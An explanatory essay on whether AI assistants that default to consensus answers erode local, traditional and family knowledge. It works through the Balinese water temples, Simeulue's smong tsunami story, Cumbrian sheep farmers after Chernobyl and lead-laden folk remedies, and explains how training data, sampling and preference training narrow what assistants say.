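# Preserving local and family knowledge when AI assistants default to consensus answers

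## What is local knowledge, and what is a consensus answer?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that uses a large language model to answer questions in conversation. People now ask assistants questions about coughs, crops, recipes and repairs that they might once have asked a parent, an elder or a neighbour. Assistants tend to give whatever answer is most common in their sources. Some researchers worry that this erodes knowledge held by families, communities and small groups, and a few fear a lasting narrowing of what a whole society knows, which they call knowledge collapse. Whether they are right depends largely on what kind of knowledge is involved and how it is lost.

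Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies the design of responsible AI systems at Cornell University, described an example of the problem from his own family in *Holes in the web*, an October 2025 essay in Aeon. A few years earlier, his father had learned that he had a tongue tumour that showed signs of being malignant. The hospital doctors recommended surgery, as did Dennison's older sister, who is also a doctor. His parents feared that an operation would damage his father's speech. His father trusted a herb-infused oil that he used to collect on every visit to his home village in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, from a vaithiyar, a practitioner of the traditional system called Siddha medicine. Dennison researched the question online for days (without a chatbot), found plenty of support for surgery, and sided with his sister. The family set a date, but his father used his daughter's pregnancy as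 a distraction, let the date go by, and kept taking the oil in secret. After several months the tumour shrank, and eventually it disappeared.

Dennison still finds it hard to believe that the oil did this, and ends the essay by admitting to not knowing. That seems right, because we can't credit the oil without knowing what the tumour would have done without it. Dennison also mentions no biopsy, and signs of malignancy don't confirm cancer. Tumours very occasionally go away by themselves, too. Kumaresan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) described a tongue tumour that regressed after doctors took a sample of it in *Oral Tongue Spontaneous Tumor Regression After Biopsy*, and knew of only a handful of earlier reports for cancers of the mouth.

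That rarity would count in the oil's favour if somebody had picked out this patient before anyone knew the outcome. But the story reached print because the tumour vanished, and the families of people who took an oil and got worse have less reason to write for a magazine. The happy ending doesn't make the surgeons' advice bad either, since advice can suit most patients even when one does well by ignoring it. The case is perhaps a reason to test the oil, but it is better evidence about the family than about the medicine. The family had two bodies of knowledge to draw on, and Dennison gave one of them authority because it was the one that appeared most on screen.

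### Kinds of knowledge

Local knowledge is what people know from living and working in a particular place. The best-known account of why it matters is by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek accepted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, but said they would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by using cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is idle. Such facts go out of date quickly. They are also lost in statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter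 to the decision. Hayek therefore wanted the decision left to the "man on the spot".

Hayek thought the "man on the spot" also needed information from beyond his immediate surroundings, which prices could supply. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without learning why. An AI assistant could similarly supply outside facts and leave the decision to the person on the spot. It could also do what Hayek feared planners would do, and replace local decisions with ones made without local knowledge.

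Traditional knowledge is local knowledge that a community hands down over generations, often by word of mouth. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses a similar definition and adds that none is accepted internationally. The ICCA Consortium, an association that supports lands conserved by Indigenous peoples and local communities, uses "traditional" in its guide *Traditional knowledge* to describe how people acquire and use the knowledge, whatever its age. The guide includes constant adaptation among the recognised features of such knowledge, although the word "traditional" misleads people into thinking of something old and fixed. Dennison's Aeon essay describes the Neeruganti community of Bengaluru, whose name comes from the Kannada word for water. For centuries they managed the city's chain of cascading lakes. They controlled the flow, shared out the water, dredged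 silt from the tanks and cleared the channels that fed them. They also told farmers which crops to grow, changing their advice with the rains.

Family knowledge is local knowledge held by one household or kin group, such as recipes, remedies, skills, stories, and who reacted badly to which drug. Siddha medicine belongs to a whole region. But one man's family knew how much he minded about his speech and how long he had relied on the oil, and Dennison could not have learned either from a website.

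Minority knowledge is knowledge whose holders are too few, or have left too little in writing, to count for much in an assistant's sources. The second condition can hold without the first. More than 86 million people speak Tamil, which is more than live in most countries, yet by the figures in Aeon Tamil makes up 0.04 per cent of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages and one of the main sources of training text. Hindi has about 7.5 per cent of the world's people and 0.2 per cent of the archive. For English the shares are roughly 20 and 44. Some of what goes missing with a language is very specific. Dennison cites research on medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, in which more than three quarters of 12,495 plant uses turned up in only one local language. (Researchers had managed to write all of those down, so the count leaves out whatever nobody told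 them.)

Any of these kinds of knowledge can be tacit, meaning that its holder cannot fully put the skill or judgement into words. In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already worked out a theory of this in a journal article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), which pointed out that a cyclist may have no idea how cyclists keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. His explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole, such as a performance or a face, while merely relying on its parts, such as small muscular acts or facial features. Nobody can attend to a part and rely on it in this way at the same moment, so a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

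Polanyi accepted that people teach skills and that motion studies can pick out the movements. But he argued that motion studies are always incomplete, and that someone who has learned the fragments of a skill must still discover the knack of putting them together. A teacher's words work only because the pupil's own effort supplies what they leave out. One of his examples is a file of 550 facial features that the British police used to assemble likenesses of suspects. Even with all those parts to choose from, the finished picture was only one clue among others, though a witness might recognise the man at a glance.

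Some of what experts know is tacit too, and as hard to write down as anything a vaithiyar knows. Polanyi's other main example is medicine. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned at the bedside to recognise them. The hospital doctors who disliked the look of the father's tongue were presumably using this sort of knowledge.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical know-how, such as sailing, shearing sheep or riding a bicycle, where situations are similar but never quite identical, so a rulebook is of limited help. He was explaining why grand state schemes failed, from German scientific forestry to the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, and he argued that formal order always depends on informal practices that it does not recognise and could not create.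 I think the book suggests that this argument applies only partly to AI assistants. Scott did not oppose all planning, and he blamed the disasters on a combination of causes that included an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it, whereas farmers are not forced to consult a chatbot.

The economist Paul Seabright raised a different objection in *The Aestheticising Vice*, a review of Scott's book. He used to tell people about a vineyard whose owners trusted textbook knowledge and grew rich, and none of his listeners expected the story to end well. He argued that people like stories in which textbook knowledge fails, but forget this preference as soon as a child falls ill or they have to board a plane. Dennison's story about the tumour is the kind Seabright distrusts, as are many stories about local knowledge, and a collection of them is weak evidence about how often the locals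 are right.

Hayek, Polanyi and Scott also implicitly disagree about how much of this knowledge a person could type into a chat window. Hayek's shipper could explain it in a sentence, if anyone asked in time. Scott's sheep shearer could offer some rules of thumb, and Polanyi's cyclist almost nothing.

### What an assistant has to go on

A developer first trains a large language model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly each time so that the correct next token becomes more likely. To predict well, the model has to learn a great deal of grammar, facts and common ways of arguing. Next, in preference training, people or other models rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Many assistants also use retrieval, fetching documents when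 the user asks a question. Knowledge of a particular village or family therefore reaches an answer mainly through the training text, the retrieved documents or the user's own words. If it is in none of them, the model can at most guess from general principles.

A consensus answer is the most common or most officially backed answer in an assistant's sources, given without regard to the asker's circumstances. For example, "have the surgery" may be both the most common and the best advice on a suspicious tongue tumour, but it is a consensus answer if the assistant gives it without considering what the patient fears losing or is already taking. A consensus answer may also differ from the scientific consensus, because the most common claim on the web may be a popular error.

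Dennison reports in Aeon that a chatbot serving more than 8 million farmers in four countries in Asia and Africa takes its advice mostly from government advisories and international development organisations. A senior leader behind the chatbot acknowledged to Dennison that it leaves out many local practices that might work, because the research literature does not document them. Using recognised sources helps the operator defend itself if something goes wrong. It also protects farmers, since a bad remedy sent to 8 million of them does far more damage than one recommended by a neighbour.

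### Four ways knowledge drops out

Some local knowledge has never been written down. The Neeruganti elders still advise on projects to restore Bengaluru's lakes, but their knowledge exists only in speech, in their own language, so an assistant has nothing to learn it from. Documenting such knowledge can solve part of this problem. SEVA, an Indian non-profit founded in 1992, has documented more than 8,600 local farming and animal husbandry practices by going from village to village.

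Sometimes an assistant leaves out local knowledge that has been written down. This could happen with SEVA's files. Funders question the scientific legitimacy of the recorded practices, and universities see little incentive to test them; some have suggested that SEVA pay for the studies itself. SEVA struggles to win support without validation, which it cannot afford without that support. A practice recorded in those files but not in any journal would be missing from the sources of a chatbot like the farming one. An assistant may also give the more common answer even when a practice appeared in its training text.

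Sometimes a user knows something but sets it aside. Dennison grew up with traditional practices as part of daily life and knew about the oil, but gave it little weight compared with what was online. The father had heard the same advice and held on to what he knew. It is hard to observe people setting knowledge aside in this way, because the record may be intact and the person who knows is still there. It is also not always a loss, since Dennison was right to discount the oil if it does nothing.

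Sometimes nobody learns the local knowledge any more. Bengaluru turned to borewells and distant dams, and from the late 1960s the Green Revolution brought in crops that need a lot of water and fertiliser. The Neerugantis lost their role, and many left to find other work. This happened decades before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Dennison writes in Aeon that generative AI may be speeding up the erasure of local knowledge but is not its root cause. Blaming assistants therefore requires evidence of a loss beyond the one already under way.

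These failures can coincide, and the worst cases seem to require at least two of them. Dharan Ashok, chief architect of Thannal, an organisation that revives natural building techniques in India, told Dennison that he had missed the chance to learn how to make a certain limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew had died. Nobody else had learned the method or written it down. An apprentice would have been enough to save it. A written recipe would have saved part of it, though if Polanyi is right, the next brickmaker would have had to rediscover the knack. Oral knowledge can pass through apprentices for centuries without being written down, and an assistant trained on documents would know nothing about it.

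## When is local knowledge better than the consensus answer?

An assistant that leaves out local knowledge does harm only if the knowledge was worth having. Stories about wise villagers can't show whether it was, for the reason Seabright gave. But in a few famous cases, researchers later measured what had happened, or at least interviewed the people who were there.

### Balinese water temples

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali repeatedly flood their terraces with water from shared canals and then drain them. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak and agree on an irrigation schedule at its meetings. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner et al., 2017) dates the subaks to the 11th century. Leaders of neighbouring subaks meet at water temples to negotiate who plants when.

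The schedule has to balance water shortages against pests. If everyone plants at once, everyone needs water at once, and the farmers at the bottom of the canal run short. If neighbours plant at different times, pests can always move to a growing field, whereas leaving a large area fallow at the same time starves them. Lansing and colleagues model this with two farmers, one upstream of the other, who could each harvest one unit of rice. If they plant together, the downstream farmer loses a share δ to water shortage. If they plant apart, each loses a share ρ to pests, so the pair loses 2ρ. Planting together gives the larger total harvest whenever 2ρ is greater than δ. Pests also give the upstream farmer a selfish reason to share water. In a survey of 150 farmers, those upstream worried more about pests and the rest worried more about water.

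In the 1970s the Indonesian government brought the Green Revolution's high-yielding rice, fertilisers and pesticides to Bali. Officials took scheduling rights away from the subaks and told each farmer to plant the new rice as often as possible. By 1977 it covered 70 per cent of the terraces in southern Bali. Harvests rose at first, but within two years agricultural and irrigation workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". According to Lansing and colleagues, harvests began to recover only when farmers returned to synchronised planting of their own accord. An evaluation team from the Asian Development Bank later conceded this.

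J. Stephen Lansing, an anthropologist, had tried to tell development officials in the 1980s that the temple rituals managed the water, but they persisted with their plan, according to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*. So Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a simulation, which they published in 1993. Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, in *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case for students, explain how it worked. It covered 172 subaks along two rivers and calculated rainfall, river flow, irrigation demand, rice growth and pests for each of them month by month. Kremer first fed in the real rainfall and planting schedules and checked the predicted harvests against the real ones, which they matched well. Then he held the environment constant and changed only the schedules. When each subak chose its own schedule at random, the model gave 4.9 tonnes of rice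 per hectare. Yields were highest when subaks planted in the clusters that the temples had actually organised, and higher than when the whole watershed planted at once. Wei and colleagues also cite field data that put pest losses at about 1 per cent with synchronised harvests and upwards of 50 per cent with continual cropping. (When Lansing and Kremer demonstrated the program, officials agreed that it was useful, judged it too technical for farmers, and had it put in their own irrigation offices.)

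The 2017 model left out the temples and asked whether farmers could find a good pattern by themselves. It put 10,000 simulated farms on a square grid and started each on one of four schedules at random. A farm's harvest was

H = 5 − a/(0.1 + p) − b·w,

where p is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule, w is the share of all farms on it, and a and b set how badly pests and water shortage hurt. In one run a was 0.5 and b was 9.6. With the schedules scattered at random, p and w are both about a quarter, and the harvest comes to about 1.2. If neighbours form blocks that share a schedule, while the four schedules still divide the landscape evenly, p rises to nearly 1, w stays at a quarter and the harvest reaches about 2.1. If everybody adopts one schedule, H falls below zero, which means the crop fails.

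Simulated farmers who copied whichever neighbour had the best harvest settled into blocks within about ten planting cycles, or five years. The blocks were similar in size to the patches in satellite images of six real rice-growing regions. Copying a random neighbour worked worse, but harvests rose about as quickly when farmers copied the majority of their neighbours as when they copied the most successful one. Following a consensus was therefore a good strategy as long as the consensus was local.

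Some anthropologists dispute parts of this. Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, accused Lansing of reading the sources to fit a theory and rejected the claim that farmers ran irrigation without any involvement of lords. She also drew on Andrew Vayda's argument that the pest explosion might have had other causes, and that the two main insect pests had been much less of a threat in earlier times. The dispute about lords has little bearing on whether the schedules worked, but Vayda's argument matters because the Green Revolution changed the rice, the chemicals and the timing together, so comparing before and after can't separate their effects. The recovery is better evidence that the schedules worked. The simulation also supports this, although one of its builders already believed in the temples' role.

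### The smong story

On Simeulue, an island off Sumatra, *smong* means "the ocean coming onto the land". A tsunami devastated the island in 1907, and the survivors turned it into a story that taught people to run to the hills after a long earthquake. In The World's *Some people on Indonesia’s Simeulue island relied on folklore* (2024), Mohd Riswan, then 72, recalled hearing the story from his father at bedtime.

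On 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck 40 kilometres from the northern tip of Simeulue island. The tsunami killed seven of the 78,128 islanders, according to local government figures in *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006). The village of Langi was closest to the earthquake, and its people had eight minutes after the shaking stopped to reach ground 30 metres above the sea. The wave was 10 to 15 metres high and left only the village's concrete foundations, but none of the 800 or so inhabitants died.

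In this case, local knowledge mainly made up for a lack of expert advice. No warning system covered the Indian Ocean in 2004, and even in the best case analysts would have needed at least ten minutes to make a prediction. The wave reached Langi before then. Government agencies also had no evacuation plans for the coast, despite the region's history of tsunamis.

McAdoo and colleagues compared Simeulue with Jantang, a town of about 10,000 on the Sumatran mainland. People there had about 20 minutes to escape, yet by some reports well over half of them died. None of the four survivors they interviewed had connected the shaking with a wave. But Jantang differed in other ways too. Separatists were fighting the Indonesian army in the area, so people mistook the roar of the sea for gunfire and stayed indoors, as they usually did when they heard shooting. Even if they had recognised the danger, they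 might have hesitated to run into hills where the rebels were known to be. Simeulue had mostly escaped the war and had high ground close to its villages. The terrain and the peace probably explain some of the difference in deaths, but it's hard to believe they explain all of it, because 800 people are unlikely to leave a village in eight minutes unless they already agree on what an earthquake means.

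The story isn't very accurate as history. Over the years, islanders merged two successive earthquakes into one, according to the Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives*. The instruction still survived. But it was no use in Sri Lanka or Somalia, where people could not feel the 2004 earthquake. They had hours before the wave arrived, and a warning system could have saved many of them.

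### Sheep and caesium

British hill farmers got expert advice after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, but much of it was bad. Rain washed radioactive caesium out of the passing cloud onto the fells (open hills) of Cumbria, in northwest England. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* recounts that in May, ministry officials found lamb there with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

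Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* uses interviews with Cumbrian farmers to describe the ban on moving and slaughtering sheep after Chernobyl. After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely, though for a smaller area, and about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne published the paper in 1992. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. The fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil to the grass to the sheep. Wynne's account doesn't suggest that the farmers had foreseen this, but some ecologists told him that they themselves had, and that the government's advisers ignored them.

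The farmers did know about sheep. Officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but valley grass is so scarce that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another official mentioned straw as feed, which astonished a farmer who had never heard of a sheep that would look at it. Scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on plots and fencing sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

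Many of the farmers also believed that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists answered that they could tell the sources apart, because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl had about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while Sellafield's older material had about ten to one. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were partly right, but their suspicion rested largely on the authorities' secrecy about the fire, which was a good reason for distrust but could not show where the caesium came from.

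Farmers who had lost money may also have remembered their warnings as clearer than they were. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of later research modelled on Wynne's, calls it hardly surprising that people distrust experts after a local environmental problem. But the reviewer accepts that the official advice was based on a false model of the soil.

### Remedies that poison

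Families hand down mistakes as well. Some Hispanic families treat upset stomachs and teething pain with greta or azarcon, two fine orange powders that can contain up to 90 per cent lead, according to *Lead and Cultural Consumer Items* (2021). *Childhood Lead Exposure Associated with the Use of Kajal* (Schwarcz, Begay and colleagues, 2013) reports lead exposure from a traditional eye cosmetic that a refugee family had brought from Afghanistan to New Mexico. They put it on their children's eyelids to keep their eyes healthy, but it was 54 per cent lead. The four-month-old son had 33.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and US health officials then used a reference value of 5. Neither he nor his sibling had any symptoms.

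Other children have had much higher levels. *Folk prescription for treating rhinitis* (Ying, Markowitz and Yan, 2018) describes three who had used folk nasal sprays for a blocked or runny nose. Their blood held 91, 91 and 105 micrograms per decilitre, and they had severe abdominal pain, headaches and fatigue.

Families can't easily notice this kind of mistake. Most children with lead poisoning don't look or act sick, and nobody can see or taste lead in a remedy (California Department of Public Health, 2025). Most stomach upsets also get better on their own, so a powder given for one will usually seem to have worked. In *Lead poisoning in a 6-month-old infant*, Duan, Yan and colleagues (2023) reported a case in which the mother denied that her baby had been near any lead. Doctors found the source, a traditional external medicine the mother had been using, only after they tested both parents'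 blood and asked about her high result.

Family experience is also a poor guide to whether honey is safe for babies. Bacterial spores can settle in a baby's large intestine and produce botulinum toxin, which causes constipation, drooping eyelids and a weak cry, according to NEJM Clinician. Most babies who fall ill probably swallowed spores in dust rather than honey, but keeping honey from children under 12 months is the only known way to prevent the disease, according to the California Department of Public Health's *For Parents and Families*. A grandmother who gave honey to ten babies without trouble may sincerely think it safe, but no family has enough babies to reveal a rare danger. If honey made one baby in a thousand ill, there would be a 99 per cent chance that all ten stayed well. Even if it made one in four ill, the chance would be about 6 per cent.

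Modern products can carry the same danger. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 28 confirmed and 20 probable cases of infant botulism in an outbreak linked to a brand of powdered formula (*Investigation Update*, 2025). But officials could compare babies in many states and the formula could be taken off the shelves, which is harder to do with a family habit.

### Weighing the two

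Statisticians have a standard way to combine two imperfect estimates, which is to give more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a farming guide recommends planting on 1 May. The best date on each farm differs from this, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical difference) of s days. A family has its own estimate for its own farm, with a typical error of f days. A blend gives weight w to the family and 1 − w to the guide. If the two errors are independent, the blend's average squared error is

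w²f² + (1 − w)²s².

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + f²),

and the blend's typical error is then √(s²f² / (s² + f²)).

If the guide's typical error (s) is 10 days and the family's (f) is 6, the family's date gets a weight of 100/136, or about 0.74. If the family favours 15 May, the blended date is 11 May. The blend's typical error is about 5.1 days, so even a family that knows its land well gains a little by also using the guide. If f is 20, the family's weight falls to 0.2 and the blend's error is about 8.9 days, still slightly better than the guide's.

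This depends on neither source being biased, or consistently wrong in one direction. Suppose the family's date is 20 days too late on average, perhaps because it dates from a variety that ripened faster. If the family still gets a weight of 0.74, the blend's typical error is about 15.6 days, so the farmer would do better to ignore the family and follow the guide. The errors must also be independent. If the family once took its date partly from the same guide, both are likely to miss in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, even the best blend misses by about 5.96 days, so the guide adds almost nothing to the family's date.

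The rule also needs a value for f, and nobody knows f for an untested belief. Confidence is a poor substitute, since the scientists in Cumbria were confident about the three weeks, and parents who give azarcon are presumably confident too.

The formula also treats errors of the same size as equally bad in either direction. That is reasonable for a planting date, up to a point, but half a dose of azarcon is not a sensible compromise between giving it and withholding it. For a yes-or-no choice, it makes more sense to compare how bad each mistake would be. If a remedy would do 100 times as much harm when the family is wrong as it would do good when the family is right, parents should use it only if they are more than 99 per cent sure. The same reasoning supports the tradition on Simeulue. If staying put during a tsunami is 100 times as bad as climbing the hills unnecessarily, a 1 per cent chance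 of a wave is enough reason to run. Islanders evacuate after large earthquakes every few years, and most of the time no tsunami comes. When another earthquake lifted part of the island in March 2005, the sea seemed to have retreated, and people stayed in the hills much longer for fear that it would come back. That was uncomfortable, but far less harmful than staying put during a tsunami would have been.

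### Which questions favour local knowledge

Local knowledge has the most to offer when the right answer varies a lot from place to place, because the general answer is then often wrong for any particular place. Planting dates, grazing and irrigation all vary in this way. Lead is poisonous everywhere, so a family's opinion about whether it is safe deserves no weight, however long they have held it.

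Feedback reduces f, the error in the family's knowledge. Suppose the weather varies so much that one season tells the family the best planting date only to within 18 days. The weight on the family's answer should then be about 0.24 after one season. After nine seasons, the error shrinks to 18/√9, or 6 days, and the weight rises to 0.74. This works only if the family can see how each season turned out and the best date stays the same. If the climate shifts, forty years of experience may be a worse guide than the last ten. Long observation also helps little without feedback, as with honey.

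The smong story doesn't fit this pattern well, since the islanders had only one tsunami to learn from, almost a century earlier. Their rule worked because earthquakes are hard to miss and running uphill does little harm if no tsunami comes. It also helped that no other warning could have reached them in time.

Many practical questions need both kinds of knowledge. The advice to the farmers needed soil chemists' knowledge of how long caesium stays available in peat and the farmers' knowledge of whether a flock could live on valley grass. It failed on both because the officials used the wrong chemistry and didn't ask the farmers about the grazing. The doctors treating Dennison's father deserved nearly all the weight on how the tumour would behave, since no family sees enough tumours to learn from them, but not on how much his speech mattered to him.

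## Why do assistants give consensus answers, and how uniform are they?

The simplest reason assistants give consensus answers is that other knowledge is missing from their sources. An assistant can't consider a family's planting date if none of its sources include it. An unusual answer may also be in the training text but come up rarely because of how developers turn that text into an assistant, or the company that runs the assistant may leave it out on purpose. More text in Tamil, for example, would help with missing knowledge but not with answers a company leaves out from caution.

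### What the training text leaves out

The imbalance between languages in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, has hardly changed since Dennison described it in Aeon. Dennison put English at 44 per cent of the archive, Hindi at 0.2 per cent and Tamil at 0.04 per cent. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives 41 per cent for English and 0.049 per cent for Tamil in March 2026. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives 40.6 per cent for English in July, and *Chitrakshara* (2026) gives the same 0.2 per cent for Hindi. Other rich countries' languages are also well represented. German has 1.6 per cent of the world's speakers but 5.7 per cent of the archive's pages, while Arabic has 4.1 per cent of the speakers but 0.7 per cent of the pages (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026).

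These are shares of an archive, and the web itself may look different. OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that Hindi makes up 3.8 per cent of web content and English only 20 per cent, give or take a fifth. It also estimates that Hindi has 5.7 per cent of the world's speakers, about 1.5 times its share of web content. By Dennison's figures, the ratio is nearly 40. OBDILCI relies partly on estimates rather than counts, so the true ratio may lie in between. But if OBDILCI is even roughly right, most of the Hindi shortfall comes from which pages a crawler collects. That would be good news, because a crawler is easier to change than how much people write in Hindi. Common Crawl accepts that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and says it is working on this.

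Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages, so even 0.04 per cent of it would be about 120 million pages of Tamil. The kind of Tamil matters more than the amount. In *Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe building a Tamil language model from scratch. For their first model they gathered 37.4 billion tokens, 98 per cent of them from Common Crawl. They had 0.48 billion tokens of modern literary books, 0.19 billion of colloquial dialogue, and 0.057 billion of classical and cultural writing, which was so little that they repeated it more than five times in training. Many printed books existed only as scans. In one batch of 8,053 files from the Tamil Digital Library, 5,006 were only page images or had no text. A 225-page book for teaching spoken Tamil contained no Tamil characters, because its Tamil was in Latin letters or an obsolete encoding.

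People also type Tamil differently from how newspapers and textbooks write it. When the team opened a later model to the public, an AI labeller classed 45 per cent of the messages from the first two days as "Tanglish", which is Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English, with no standard spelling. Only 13 per cent were in Tamil script. So someone asking about a grandmother's remedy may well type in a kind of Tamil that is rare in the training text, and the remedy itself probably appears there even less often.

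In some languages, state media supply a substantial share of the online text, and so of what a model trained on web text learns from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted pages from state media in a large multilingual collection of web text. In several languages with little online text, the outlets of one or a few states supplied between 5 and 18 per cent of the pages. State media supplied only 1 per cent of the Russian pages and 0.2 per cent of the Chinese ones, because those languages have so much other writing online.

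Models are getting better at neglected languages. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, then compared the result with the original. Quality closely followed the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (correlation 0.86), so each tenfold increase in share went with roughly the same improvement. But the penalty for rare languages has been shrinking with successive models. These are gains in language skill, and an assistant could come to write perfect Kannada without learning anything the Neerugantis knew about Bengaluru's lakes.

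### Picking the next word

Dennison's second explanation for consensus answers is that models are optimised to predict the most probable next token. Suppose 60 per cent of the references to favourite foods in the training text are to pizza, 30 per cent to pasta and 10 per cent to biryani. An assistant asked for a favourite food 100 times might answer "pizza" more than 60 times and never mention biryani. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of the research, similarly claims that next-token prediction itself favours the most likely continuation and smooths over outliers.

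Assistants do often behave like this, but next-word prediction alone doesn't explain it. Training gives the model no credit for naming the likeliest word. The model has to assign a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. In the food example, if the model gives pizza, pasta and biryani the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average penalty is

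−(0.6 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃).

The average penalty is smallest, at 0.90, when the model's probabilities match the true shares. A model that exaggerated the majority by giving probabilities of 78, 20 and 2 per cent would have an average penalty of 1.02. A model that was certain of pizza would receive an infinite penalty the first time somebody wrote "pasta". So this stage of training pushes the model to reproduce the mixture of answers in its sources, including the minority ones.

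The exaggeration can arise later, when the assistant writes its answer. A program draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 the program squares them, so 0.6 for pizza, 0.3 for pasta and 0.1 for biryani become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 78, 20 and 2 per cent after rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of pizza approaches 100 per cent. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities reach some total, such as 0.9. Pizza and pasta together reach 0.9, so biryani would never be chosen, even at temperature 1. Whoever runs the assistant can change both settings without retraining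 the model.

Dennison's account is partly right. Models learn a claim better when it appears often and in many contexts, so they may retain almost nothing of one that occurs only a handful of times. But even a model that reproduced its sources perfectly would do little for minority knowledge. A farming practice described on one page in 10,000 would come up in about one answer in 10,000. At temperature 1, users as a whole would see pizza, pasta and biryani in the right proportions, but each person who asked once would see only one dish.

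Random variety isn't much use to a farmer, because a planting date drawn at random from everything written about rice would usually be wrong for their field. A farmer needs the likely answers to change with the circumstances, and to some extent they do. If someone asking about food mentions living in Chennai, biryani should become more likely, because texts about eating in Chennai mention it more. Some consensus answers therefore result from questions that leave out such details.

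### Ratings from people who disagree

Preference training can amplify a majority even when the earlier training didn't. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a scoring model that gives each answer a single number, r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then supposed to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developer then adjusts the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing it too much. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and a smaller β gives the scores more weight.

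Suppose raters choose between "plant in May" and "plant in June". Seventy per cent live where May is right, 30 per cent live where June is right, and all of them answer correctly for their own district. To fit these choices, the two scores must differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the assistant began by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.25, it will end up saying May 97 per cent of the time. The scoring model had no information about where the raters lived, so it treated the June answers as a minority preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) call such missing information hidden context. If the question had named the district, the scoring model could have learned both answers.

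Preference training can also favour vague answers. Suppose 45 per cent of raters like answer A best, 45 per cent like B best, and 10 per cent like C, a cautious general answer that is everyone else's second choice. C beats A by 55 to 45 because B's supporters prefer C to A, and it beats B by the same margin. C therefore gets the highest score, although 90 per cent of raters prefer another answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that preference training in effect combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule known for rewarding widely acceptable second choices.

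These are toy examples, but research on real models points the same way. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared eight families of open models before and after post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model once it has learned to predict text. They asked each model for a solution to the climate crisis in 64 different wordings, 50 times each, at temperature 1, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave the most varied answers. If next-word prediction were mainly to blame, they should have been narrow already. (They may still have been narrower than the writing they learned from, since the comparison doesn't include human writers.)

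Post-training also changed which solutions the models suggested. Renewable energy became far more common. Peter and colleagues describe it as almost 50 times more likely in the larger finished models than in the small base ones, but that figure is a ratio of odds, so the difference in frequency is smaller than it sounds. If renewable energy had appeared in 10 per cent of the base models' answers, odds 45 times as high would put it in about 83 per cent. Socio-political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. One base model from Google, for instance, called for a transformation of society that started from climate change as a matter of social and economic justice. After post-training, it recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

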